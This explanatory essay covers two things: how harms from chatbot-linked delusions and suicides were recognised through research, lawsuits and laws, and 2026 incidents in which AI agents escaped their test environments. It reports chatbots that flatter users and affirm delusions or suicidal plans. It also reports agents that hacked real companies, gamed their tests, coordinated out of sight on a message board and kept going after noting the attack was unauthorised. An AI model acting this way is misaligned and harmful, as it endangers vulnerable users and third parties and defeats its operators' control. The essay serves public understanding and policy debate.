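In the mid-1960s Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote ELIZA, now recognised as the first chatbot. It picked out keywords from what a user typed and turned them into questions, as some psychotherapists do. Smithsonian magazine's *Why the Computer Scientist Behind the World’s First Chatbot Dedicated His Life* recounts that his secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. In 1976 he wrote that brief contact with a simple program could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". He seems to have meant that people believed the program understood them, not that they became mentally ill.

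*Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021), a long list of possible harms compiled by researchers at the AI company DeepMind, came closer to the later cases. Language models, the systems behind modern chatbots, learn from huge amounts of text to predict the next words. One risk, marked "anticipated" rather than "observed", was that people would take a fluent chatbot for something like a person and rely on it for psychotherapy. The researchers also cited a 2020 test in which medical practitioners asked a chatbot whether an imaginary patient should end their life, and it answered that they should. They pointed out that a real patient might act on such advice, but they classed the answer as misinformation and did not consider a chatbot that keeps agreeing with someone for weeks.

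Other researchers were studying that habit of agreement, which they call sycophancy. A sycophantic model agrees with or flatters the user at the expense of truth or the user's interests. An early study, which *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) summarises, found that larger models were more likely to repeat the answer a user preferred. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) then found sycophancy in all five AI assistants they tested, and traced part of it to training. Companies ask people to choose between answers, train a second model to predict those choices, and adjust the assistant so that the second model scores its answers highly. People tended to choose answers that matched their own views, and sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one, so an assistant trained on their choices can learn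 to flatter.

Later work complicates this explanation. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) tested 13 versions of openly available models from different stages of training. Even the earliest versions gave weight to whatever a user claimed. The tendency to drop an answer because the user objects was largely absent from them, but appeared in every version that had gone through the later stages. This second tendency is probably more dangerous for someone with a growing delusion, since the chatbot may raise a sensible doubt and then withdraw it when the user protests.

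None of this research concerned mental illness. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, a psychiatrist at Aarhus University in Denmark, made the connection in an August 2023 editorial, nine months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. According to *ChatGPT psychosis?* (Dolan, 2025), he argued that talking to something that seems alive, while knowing it is a machine, might set off psychosis in people prone to it, especially if the chatbot confirmed their far-fetched ideas. Psychosis is a loss of contact with reality that often includes delusions, which are fixed false beliefs that resist evidence. Østergaard had no verified cases, so he made up examples, such as a user who believes that he and ChatGPT have devised a plan to save the planet.

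Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots* quotes Østergaard describing his original concern as a "gut feeling". A gut feeling is weak evidence, but he proposed a mechanism, said who was at risk and described the symptoms, so other psychiatrists could check whether he was right.

### From one death to a pattern

A case similar to Østergaard's invented one had already occurred. In March 2023 the Belgian newspaper La Libre reported that a man had died by suicide after talking for six weeks with a chatbot, also called Eliza, from the company Chai Research. He had been anxious about climate change and came to believe that Eliza and AI could solve it. According to The Markup's *In AI We Don't Trust* (2023), the chat logs showed that the chatbot encouraged him when he expressed suicidal thoughts. His widow was sure he would still be alive without it. Belgium's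 state secretary for digitalisation called for better protection of AI users, according to La Libre's *A serious precedent that must be taken very seriously* (2023).

The story spread abroad but had limited value as a warning of wider risk. It involved one man, an anonymous family and an app that few people had heard of, so readers could treat it as a freak event.

The first American case to attract wide attention was that of Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida who died by suicide in February 2024. He had spent months talking to a character on Character.AI, a service where users talk to invented or famous personalities. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google in October 2024. Her suit led news outlets to report on the danger of "companion" chatbots for children, but most adults used general assistants such as ChatGPT and had little reason to think the danger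 applied to them.

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the main model in ChatGPT. Users soon posted screenshots of it praising absurd business plans and a decision to stop taking medication. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. The company admitted that the model had been "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions, or reinforcing negative emotions", and that nobody had tested for sycophancy before release.

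The episode had high signal value even though nobody could identify anyone the update had injured. The maker of the world's most popular chatbot had confirmed the defect, and anyone could see it in a screenshot. The episode also gave journalists an explanation for stories they were hearing from families. In June, The New York Times described Eugene Torres, a Manhattan accountant who spent up to 16 hours a day with ChatGPT. According to Dolan, the chatbot allegedly told him he was one of a few souls sent to wake others from a false world and encouraged him to stop taking his medication.

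In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI. They alleged that he started using ChatGPT for schoolwork and came to confide in it more than in anyone else. They also alleged that it discouraged him from turning to his family and helped him plan his death, and that OpenAI's software flagged hundreds of his messages for self-harm but nothing stopped the conversations. The same month, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations.

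### "AI psychosis"

In the early 1980s, the legal scholars William Felstiner, Richard Abel and Austin Sarat described how an injury turns into a legal dispute. Someone must first see that an experience has injured them (naming), then hold somebody responsible (blaming), and then ask that party for a remedy (claiming). Many injuries never get past the first step.

People may be unable to name a harm because their society has no concept for it. In a 2007 book, the philosopher Miranda Fricker gave the example of Carmita Wood, who left her job at Cornell University in the 1970s because a professor kept molesting her. When Wood applied for unemployment benefit, she could not explain why she had left, so she cited personal reasons, and officials rejected her claim. Women who met to discuss her case found that they had all had similar experiences, and they settled on the term "sexual harassment".

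Wood at least knew something was wrong, but people with delusions often feel they have discovered something important, so they may be the last to recognise the harm.

A Danish student's experience in 2025 shows how the lack of a concept of chatbot-related delusions could harm patients. He was in his twenties, had no history of mental illness and had been using ChatGPT for his master's thesis. He uploaded about 200 pages of his diary and asked for a psychological assessment. The result impressed him so much that he began to use the chatbot intensively. Within weeks he believed that he belonged to a secret resistance movement that could predict the stock market and protect Europe from American tariffs. ChatGPT kept affirming these beliefs and urged him to hide them from people who would not understand. His family took him to a psychiatric emergency department, where he mentioned that some of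 his ideas had developed in conversation with ChatGPT. The staff did not ask further, and he kept using it in the ward.

About six months after leaving hospital, the student read a newspaper article about Americans who had developed delusions while using chatbots. The journalist had looked for Danish cases and found none, so the student got in touch. His psychiatrist read the full chat log only after this, and saw how grandiose the delusions had been. Hospital staff had known about his symptoms and his use of ChatGPT, but they had no category that connected the two.

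Journalists gave the problem a name in the middle of 2025, when the terms "ChatGPT psychosis" and "AI psychosis" spread. Relatives could now search for these terms and find others with the same story. A support group, the Human Line Project, began to collect reports through a form on its website. Dolan notes that monthly views of Østergaard's two-year-old editorial rose from about 100 to more than 1,300 between May and June 2025. The rise cannot be attributed to the name alone, because the GPT-4o episode and The New York Times's article fell in the same few weeks.

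Clinicians dispute the term "AI psychosis". It is not a recognised diagnosis, and Hudon and Stip use it only as a descriptive label in *Delusional Experiences Emerging From AI Chatbot Interactions or "AI Psychosis"*. Most published accounts describe delusions without the hallucinations that often accompany psychosis. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (2026) reports one such case, in which the patient had also taken several drugs. In *Delusions by design?*, Morrin, Nicholls and colleagues (2026) use the term "AI-associated delusions" instead, which implies less about both the illness and its cause.

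The term "AI psychosis" also draws attention away from some victims. Neither Setzer's nor Raine's family based its case on psychosis, and a doctor who asks patients only about strange beliefs could miss a teenager like Setzer or Raine. The term also implies that AI causes psychosis, so people who use it may assume a causal link that researchers have yet to show. Even so, a cautious clinical term would probably have reached fewer families, and researchers would have had much less to study without their reports.

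### What case reports can show

*You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) is one of the first accounts by clinicians of a patient who became delusional after using a chatbot. The patient, a 26-year-old medical professional, had never had psychosis before. After 36 hours without sleep, she began asking GPT-4o whether her brother, a software engineer who had died, had left behind a digital version of himself. ChatGPT warned her that it could not replace him or download his consciousness. When she pressed it, it told her that tools for "digital resurrection" were emerging and that she was "at the edge of something". Several hours later she was in hospital, convinced that she could communicate with her dead brother.

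This case is better evidence than a family's recollection because the chat logs show how the chatbot's replies and the delusion developed together. Pierre and colleagues conclude that the chatbot helped the delusion to form. But the patient was also taking a prescription stimulant, had a mood disorder and described herself as prone to magical thinking. Three months later, after another period of poor sleep, the delusion returned, largely without encouragement from ChatGPT. People with psychosis have long worked the technology of their time into their delusions, including radio and television. Pierre and colleagues accept that some of the recent coverage could reflect a moral panic.

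The Danish student had fewer of these risk factors, which makes it more plausible that the chatbot played a role. But he was under severe strain, with serious illness in his family, and mania often first appears at about his age. Nobody can know whether those two months would have gone the same way without ChatGPT.

In September 2026, Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues published the largest collection of reports so far, in *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*. They analysed responses to the Human Line Project's form from August 2025 to February 2026. After discarding duplicates and reports with too little detail, they had 185 reports, 95 from users themselves and 90 from relatives, partners, friends and others. Clinicians working in pairs read each report and judged that 102 described delusions. More than half of the 185 reports mentioned social isolation, a third the breakdown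 of a relationship, and 17% the loss of a job. Four described a death by suicide.

Among the 102 reports with delusions, the raters found that the chatbot had validated the person's beliefs in 50, or 49%. This figure includes only reports whose writers happened to mention it, because the researchers had no chat logs and the form for relatives contained no question about whether the chatbot had agreed. The true share could be much higher, though some writers may also have misunderstood conversations they had not read.

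The raters often disagreed with each other. On whether delusions were present, each pair gave the same rating for 70.8% of the reports. Some agreement would occur by luck, so the researchers calculated Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Here it was 0.52, so the raters achieved about half of the possible improvement on the roughly 39% agreement expected by chance. Kappa was also 0.52 for whether the chatbot had validated beliefs. Both values indicate moderate agreement, and a third rater settled the differences. Short accounts by distressed people do not always show whether someone had a delusion or just an odd idea.

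The study's overall figure for earlier psychiatric illness, 32%, is probably too low, because the form for reporting on someone else did not ask about it. Only 9% of those reports mentioned a psychiatric diagnosis, compared with 55% of the reports people wrote about themselves. The overall figure therefore cannot support the claim that chatbots mostly harm people who were well before.

Only 86 reports included a date for when the harm began, and most of those dates fall between April and September 2025. That timing would fit the GPT-4o update, but the update was in use for just a few days. OpenAI also gave ChatGPT a memory of past conversations that April, and the number of users was growing. A form that opened in August, just as the term "AI psychosis" was spreading, would attract people with recent stories anyway.

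Morrin and colleagues say their results are an early safety signal and do not show how common the harm is or what causes it. Two of them receive research funding from OpenAI for other work, and one leads the Human Line Project, so the team has ties to both sides of the dispute.

### A million users a week

Reports from volunteers cannot show how common a harm is, because nobody knows how many people had the same experience and did not report it. OpenAI, which can look at all its users, estimated in October 2025 that 0.07% of people who used ChatGPT in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT then had about 800 million weekly users, so those percentages represent about 560,000 and 1.2 million people.

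The numbers are alarming, but they do not show that ChatGPT made anyone ill. About one person in 300 worldwide has schizophrenia, according to the World Health Organization. If ChatGPT's users were typical, about 2.7 million of them would have schizophrenia even if the chatbot had no effect. At the worldwide suicide rate of about 9 deaths per 100,000 people a year, some 1,400 users would also die by suicide every week without any influence from ChatGPT. Many of them would have written to it beforehand, so some families would find disturbing conversations on a dead relative's phone.

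Detection errors also matter when cases are rare. If the software wrongly flagged just one user in 2,000, it would produce 400,000 false alarms a week, most of the 560,000. It could also miss cases, since a person with a well-hidden delusion may sound reasonable. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* describes an experiment with simulated users in which chatbots were especially likely to reinforce delusions that the user only hinted at.

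That review found seven articles on AI psychosis. Six were conceptual, the seventh was this experiment, and none had followed real users. Research on AI psychosis was roughly where research on smoking had been before Doll and Hill interviewed their patients.

To test whether chatbots cause delusions, Hudon and Stip propose following people over time and measuring their hours of use, sleep and symptoms, to see whether heavier use comes before worse symptoms. This would be better than collecting cases, but sleeplessness and early mania may themselves lead someone to talk to a chatbot all night. Østergaard has called for experiments in which volunteers use chatbots that agree with them to different degrees. He told Aarhus University that he is "quite certain" chatbots can cause delusions, but considers his personal opinion "quite uninteresting" until someone tests it. Trying to make people psychotic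 would be unethical, so these experiments would have to measure smaller changes, such as how firmly volunteers hold an odd belief.

*Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) suggests judging whether a chatbot has harmed someone by comparing how they fared with how they would have fared without it, or with a more responsibly designed one. The second comparison is much easier to test. OpenAI could give a randomly chosen group of users a version of ChatGPT that challenges false beliefs more firmly, and compare their rate of crisis signs with that of other users. A standard calculation shows that two groups of about two million people each, a tiny part of its user base, would give it an 80% chance of detecting a one-tenth fall in the 0.07% figure. The test would measure what people type, not how ill they are, and some might confide less in a chatbot that disagreed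 with them, so researchers would also need medical records from users who consented.

### The first rules

Legislators acted without waiting for such studies. In May 2025 New York became the first American state to pass a law on companion chatbots in general, and the law took effect that November. Companies that offer these chatbots must have a procedure for detecting signs of suicidal thoughts and referring users to a crisis service. They must also tell users that they are not talking to a human, at the start of a conversation and every three hours after that. Illinois banned AI therapy in August 2025.

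California's law, SB 243, has applied since 1 January 2026. It requires companies to have similar procedures for suicidal users and to publish them. It also adds rules for children, including a reminder every three hours to take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law in October 2025 and on the same day vetoed a stricter bill, which would have barred children from using companion chatbots unless the chatbots could not foreseeably encourage self-harm or pose certain other dangers. Touart had wanted much the same rule for leaded petrol in 1925. Newsom feared that the vetoed bill could in practice ban children from using chatbots.

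In September 2025, the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, to explain how they test and monitor their chatbots' effects on children. The inquiry gathers information and does not require the companies to change their products. That December, China's internet regulator proposed rules that would require a human to step in when a user mentions suicide.

Neither New York's law nor California's requires a company to look for delusions. The reminder that the chatbot is not human might help someone who believes it is conscious, a belief that was the most common theme in the 185 reports. But Pierre's patient fell ill even though she already understood how language models worked.

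The two laws also require procedures but don't set a level of safety that a chatbot must reach. Chatbots vary widely in how safe they are. Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026) ran 960 simulated conversations for *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, with an AI system playing people who were thinking about suicide or planning it. Another model counted harmful responses, such as validating hopelessness or discouraging human contact. The companion apps, Character.AI and Replika, averaged 15.1 per conversation. General chatbots averaged 5.0, ranging from 1.4 for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 to 12.0 for xAI's Grok 4.3, with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 2.1. Real users may behave differently from simulated ones, and OpenAI's good result is less certain because an OpenAI model did the counting. Still, a gap this large suggests that much of the harmful behaviour is avoidable.

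### Chatbots as defective products

In court, a plaintiff who claims that a product's design is defective often has to show that a safer design was possible. Lawyers had already made this kind of claim against social media companies to get round Section 230, the law that protects websites from liability for what their users post. Chatbot makers may have less protection under this law, because it does not cover anyone who is even partly responsible for creating the content, and a chatbot composes its own replies. *Behind the Curtain* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) therefore concludes that these companies probably cannot rely on it. A company could answer that its model only recombines what other people have written, in response to a user's request. *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026) reports that courts have rejected Section 230 defences for chatbots.

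In the Setzer case, Character.AI argued instead that the Constitution protects a chatbot's output as speech. In May 2025 the federal judge, Anne Conway, declined to accept this argument at that early stage and let most of Garcia's claims proceed, including the claim that the app was a defective product. Character.AI stopped under-18s from holding open-ended conversations with its chatbots that November. In January 2026 it and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms, so no jury decided whether the chatbot had contributed to Setzer's death.

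Character.AI, once valued at more than $1 billion, announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, according to Futurism's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026). The company's statement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), reports that a buyer won the auction for its platform in early December with a bid of over $32 million, subject to court approval, and that the service will keep running. Families who have not yet sued may find little money left to claim, which is a weakness of relying on lawsuits to control young companies. The tobacco companies, by contrast, were rich enough to pay their settlements over 25 years.

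OpenAI has fought the Raine case. In its November 2025 answer to the lawsuit, it said that Adam Raine had had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT, and that the chatbot had urged him more than 100 times to seek help. It also said that he had broken its terms of use, which required under-18s to have a parent's permission and barred users from bypassing its safeguards.

The first two points are about causation, and a jury would have to weigh them against the rest of the chat logs. The third resembles the tobacco companies' argument that smokers had accepted the risk, but it is weaker here because a suicidal 16-year-old is the sort of user who may ignore the terms of service, and under product law, makers are generally expected to plan for misuse they can foresee.

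Plaintiffs can also use the early warnings to argue that the harm was foreseeable, by showing a jury DeepMind's list, Østergaard's editorial and OpenAI's own account of the GPT-4o update. VandeHei and Allen point out that the companies that warn most honestly create the most evidence against themselves, and expect company lawyers to press for less candour. If those lawyers succeed, lawsuits over this harm could make the next harm harder to recognise. The companies' lawyers can use the same record to argue that their clients took the dangers seriously and tried to reduce them.

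On 1 June 2026 Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. Its 83-page complaint alleges that ChatGPT drove users to suicide and contributed to mass shootings, and it seeks to hold the chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable. In *Why Regulate Chatbots?*, Calvert (2026) expected the suit to serve as a model for other plaintiffs and to show legislators what they might ban. Eight more states, including Arizona and West Virginia, sued on 14 October. Each filed separately, but their suits share lawyers and long identical passages (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*).

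The eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of promoting ChatGPT as safe, particularly to parents, when it was not. The central question, as in the states' case against Meta, is whether the company was honest. The complaints also cite sycophancy as evidence that OpenAI manipulated users to keep them engaged and dependent. Researchers first measured sycophancy by checking whether a model repeated its user's opinions, and within four years state governments were treating it as a wrong done to consumers. OpenAI says it has built strong protections for younger users and wants to work with the states on rules for the whole industry.

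The five dates for delusions and suicide linked to chatbots, with the United States as the country for the last three, are:

1. Product in use: 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Companion apps such as Replika had smaller audiences before then.
2. First credible warning: 2021, with DeepMind's list, which covered suicide but not delusions. Østergaard gave the first reasoned warning about delusions in 2023.
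3. Public issue: 2025, after the GPT-4o update and the Raine suit.
4. Official finding: none. The FTC has opened an inquiry, and the states' complaints are allegations.
5. Binding rule: 2025, New York's law, which covers one state. The recognition lag is 4 years for suicide. For delusions the count has reached 3 years and is still running, unless the reminder that a chatbot is not human counts as a rule against them.

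## AI agents that broke into real systems: a harm predicted in advance

Researchers had warned for years that an AI system might pursue a task past the limits its operators intended. When OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had broken into another company's computers during a test, European and Californian rules already named this danger. These rules came before the first public incident, whereas rules on tobacco and leaded petrol came decades after people had started using the products. But the AI rules did not require OpenAI to tell anyone what had happened.

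### What researchers predicted

In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that anyone who starts a machine they cannot easily interrupt should be sure its purpose is what they really want. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made this worry more specific in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and fewer interruptions, so a capable system would tend to seek both, whatever its designers had asked for. His example was a chess-playing robot with no malice and a strong drive to win. Without special precautions, he wrote, it "will try to break into other machines and make copies of itself".

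Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues described a nearer problem in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016). Developers often train a system by giving it points for measurable results, and the system may find an unintended way to collect them. This is called reward hacking. A well-known early example was an agent in a boat-racing game that kept circling to hit the same targets and never finished the race. An agent with access to real computers could do something similar by stealing the answers to its test.

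A mild case of this kind occurred in 2024, when OpenAI was testing its model o1 on a hacking exercise and a fault left the target switched off. The model found a weakness in the test's setup and got the answer from there. OpenAI described the episode in its safety report on o1, but nobody outside the company was harmed, and it caused no public alarm.

### Loss of control enters the law

In July 2025 the European Commission published a code of practice for general-purpose AI. The code is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they are meeting their duties under the AI Act. Makers of the most capable models have to assess four kinds of risk, including loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.

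California followed in September 2025 with a law known as SB 53. It requires the largest developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model evades the control of its developer or user. They must also report certain incidents to the state.

The idea behind these rules reached officials largely through experts, and no victims had campaigned for them. Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher who had been warning about loss of control since 2023, chaired one of the groups that drafted the European code. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill in 2024 and asked a group of academics for advice, which legislators then used to write SB 53.

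Supporters of laws on catastrophic AI risk had no accident to point to, so they had little evidence to answer the complaint that the laws would burden companies over a hypothetical danger. One result was the high threshold in California's SB 53, which defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

### The attack on Hugging Face

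On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced that it had suffered an unusually automated cyberattack. Five days later OpenAI disclosed that its own models were responsible. Booth (2026) reports in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that Hugging Face had gone to the police before it knew this. The models had been taking a cybersecurity test in an environment that OpenAI meant to keep off the internet. They got out and broke into Hugging Face to look for material that would help them pass.

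The attack was larger than it first appeared. About 700 agents attacked Hugging Face over six days, according to an investigation by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models (Washington Examiner, *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident*, 2026). About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the company's explanation of the attack. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The agents rarely gave up. Most had already obtained the right answer by cheating, but had worked out from published material that the test might also check how they got it. They kept attacking Hugging Face for days to satisfy this check, which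 OpenAI's version of the test did not contain. Some noted in their reasoning that the attack was probably unauthorised, but carried on.

This is close to what Omohundro, Amodei and Olah had described, where a system pursues an ordinary task without regard for anyone outside that task. But Omohundro expected such systems to protect themselves, and by Amodei's account some of these agents sacrificed themselves for the group.

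A warning inside OpenAI had also failed to reach the right people. In late May, one team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet. The leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not know how significant those findings were, and the tests resumed.

The attack did limited damage, and Booth reports that neither SB 53 nor New York's similar RAISE Act required OpenAI to disclose it, because both laws require reports only of far more serious incidents. Alex Bores, the legislator who sponsored the New York law, said that the version the legislature first passed would have required disclosure, and that lobbying by OpenAI and others had weakened the bill. It is also doubtful that the AI Act's duties applied, because they cover models that companies put on the European market, and the model mainly responsible was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant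 to release.

A reporting rule that covers only catastrophes has the same flaw as Robert Kehoe's threshold for lead poisoning, which counted only children who were visibly ill. Both leave out the smaller signs that could have given people time to act.

### Four cases at Anthropic

OpenAI's disclosure led its rival Anthropic to search the records of its own tests. Anthropic reported three cases on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), and a fourth in September. In each, a version of its model Claude was doing a "capture the flag" exercise, in which it had to break into a fictional target and retrieve hidden information. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them online.

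- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target, took user data and deleted records.
- An unreleased research model broke into unrelated systems and stopped once it concluded that they were real.
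- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems in January 2026, after it had been unable to abort its task.

In July, Anthropic considered the first three cases "closer to a harness and operational failure" than a failure of alignment, meaning a failure to make a model behave as its developers intend. The models had said they were in a simulation, and their instructions gave them reason to think so. Six weeks later, Anthropic changed its verdict in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), writing that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said it believed.

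The new verdict rested partly on experiments. Researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points midway through the incident and altered the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the systems were real, the model acknowledged more often that it might do harm, but its actions hardly changed. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. When the researchers showed separate copies of the model single pieces of the evidence without the preceding events, those copies were much more likely to recognise a real system. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had interpreted the evidence in whatever way allowed it to continue, and called this biased reasoning. It called the other fault recklessness, a willingness to risk harm to finish a task.

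Some cases were worse than others. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real but assumed it was part of the exercise. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. Anthropic found no sign that any of the models had goals beyond the exercise or tried to hide what they had done.

A separate case makes it harder to blame misconfiguration for all the incidents. On 4 August the British government's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the testers had deliberately given the model internet access.

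Meta and Google then confirmed incidents of their own. CNN reported Meta's in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026), and The Indian Express reported Google's in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026).

### Focusing events and warning shots

Political scientists use the term "focusing event" for an event that draws attention to a problem. Thomas Birkland defined it in the 1990s as a sudden, fairly rare event that does harm or reveals the possibility of greater harm, and that the public and policymakers learn of at about the same time. He studied earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and found that an event is more likely to change policy if organised groups are ready to use it. Seventeen months after the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil off Alaska in March 1989, Congress passed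 an oil spill law that it had been arguing about since the 1970s.

People who work on AI safety have a related idea, the warning shot, which is an accident small enough to survive and clear enough to prompt action. Those who expect warning shots to work argue that AI improves in steps, so a weaker system should fail visibly before a stronger one can fail disastrously. A break-in at a real company may also persuade people who would never take a chess-playing robot seriously.

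Booth found that many people called the Hugging Face attack a warning shot, and OpenAI itself used the phrase in August. But the idea requires people to agree on what the warning was about, and they did not. Marius Hobbhahn, whose company Apollo Research tests models for deception, saw the attack as a wake-up call about both the risk of losing control of powerful AI and the developers' security. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group, emphasised how the models were contained. She told Booth that such test environments are "notoriously insecure" and that this one was never truly sealed, since the models could connect to a service for downloading software.

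Poor containment and the models' own behaviour can both explain the break-ins, but they call for different remedies. Stronger isolation would fix poor containment, and engineers in other dangerous industries already know how to build it. If the models' behaviour was the cause, isolation would only delay further harm. Anthropic changed its verdict even though it had all the records, which shows how hard it is to tell the two causes apart.

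People can also draw a false lesson from accidents. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined that early AI accidents would seem to happen because the systems weren't clever enough, leading developers to conclude that smarter AI is safer. Something similar nearly happened in July, when Anthropic noted that only its newest model had stopped when it recognised a real target. Anthropic said this was "consistent with more advanced models responding more appropriately", but cautioned that three incidents proved little. When researchers later re-ran that model from points before it stopped, it usually continued the attack.

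Models have improved since. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models did so about 30% of the time. A 30% rate is still far from safe, and the simulated results may not carry over to the real internet.

Warnings can lose their force when similar incidents keep happening. An OpenAI employee told Booth that the attack felt like a big warning shot from outside, but that related incidents "have been happening for a while" inside the company. METR had already documented dozens of cases across the major AI companies, according to The Decoder. Insiders therefore learned little from another escape. For the public, the later disclosures could have made escapes seem routine or shown that the problem was not confined to one careless company.

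### What the incidents changed

The incidents had their quickest effects inside the companies. OpenAI quarantined the prototype and delayed the training of its most advanced models. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on 23 July, the day it began its review, and later gave METR wide access to its records and staff. These steps were clearly caused by the incidents, since both companies gave the incidents as the reason.

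The letter *Pacing the Frontier* is harder to attribute to these incidents. It appeared on 28 July, a week after OpenAI's disclosure and two days before Anthropic's. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the signatories included Amodei, who is now Anthropic's chief executive, and OpenAI's chief scientist. They wanted the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing AI development, but did not ask for an immediate slowdown. Their main concern was AI that designs its own successors faster than people can understand or control them.

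Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) shows that this concern predates the attack. In April Anthropic revealed that an unreleased model could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades, which drew the Trump administration into deciding who could use such systems. On 4 June Anthropic called for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped with the letter's wording. Several rival companies probably needed more than a week to agree on a text, so the attack is unlikely to have prompted the letter, though it may well have persuaded some to sign. Altman called the attack the first security breach he had felt "viscerally".

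### Amodei's plan and Sacks's objection

In September, Amodei (2026) made his own proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, giving two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had begun to speed up AI development. The second was the Hugging Face attack. He accepted that it had hurt nobody and cost little, but feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over much of the internet. His plan had three steps: independent evaluators working inside each company, common limits among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt at agreement with authoritarian governments. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step.

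David Sacks, an AI adviser to President Trump, told CBS News that "this is becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). He said the leading companies could slow down without anyone's permission (Saunders, 2026, *AIPolitics 29*). According to Constantin (2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*), he would rather discipline developers through product liability lawsuits, like those against chatbot makers, than require approval in advance.

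Sacks had a point about permission, since Anthropic didn't need any to let evaluators in. His reply is weaker on the pace of development. A company that slows down alone falls behind its rivals, so each may race even if all would prefer to go slower. Liability might work for a break-in like the one at Hugging Face, but an accident costing hundreds of billions of dollars could bankrupt the developer, leaving victims with the same problem as families who have yet to sue Character.AI.

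On 30 November, Amodei (2026) published a fuller plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposing a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and a power to pace development more generally. Under the speed limit, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Anthropic's own voluntary wait is 14 days.

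In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) found the 14 days almost laughably inadequate. He assumed for the sake of argument that six more generations of Claude would follow before AI reached its most dangerous level. Six waits of 14 days would add up to 84 days, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would add up to 12 to 18 months, if each delayed the next model in full. Amodei had written in September that "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the danger. By that standard, his proposed law might provide enough time, but Anthropic's voluntary version would not.

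According to VandeHei and Allen's *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (2026), Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company was shaping the rules to suit itself. He had already attacked a draft bill that he said Anthropic had written. He objected that the bill would cover every model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations and so would eventually catch small start-ups, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). The threshold in SB 53 is ten times higher, at 10^26 operations.

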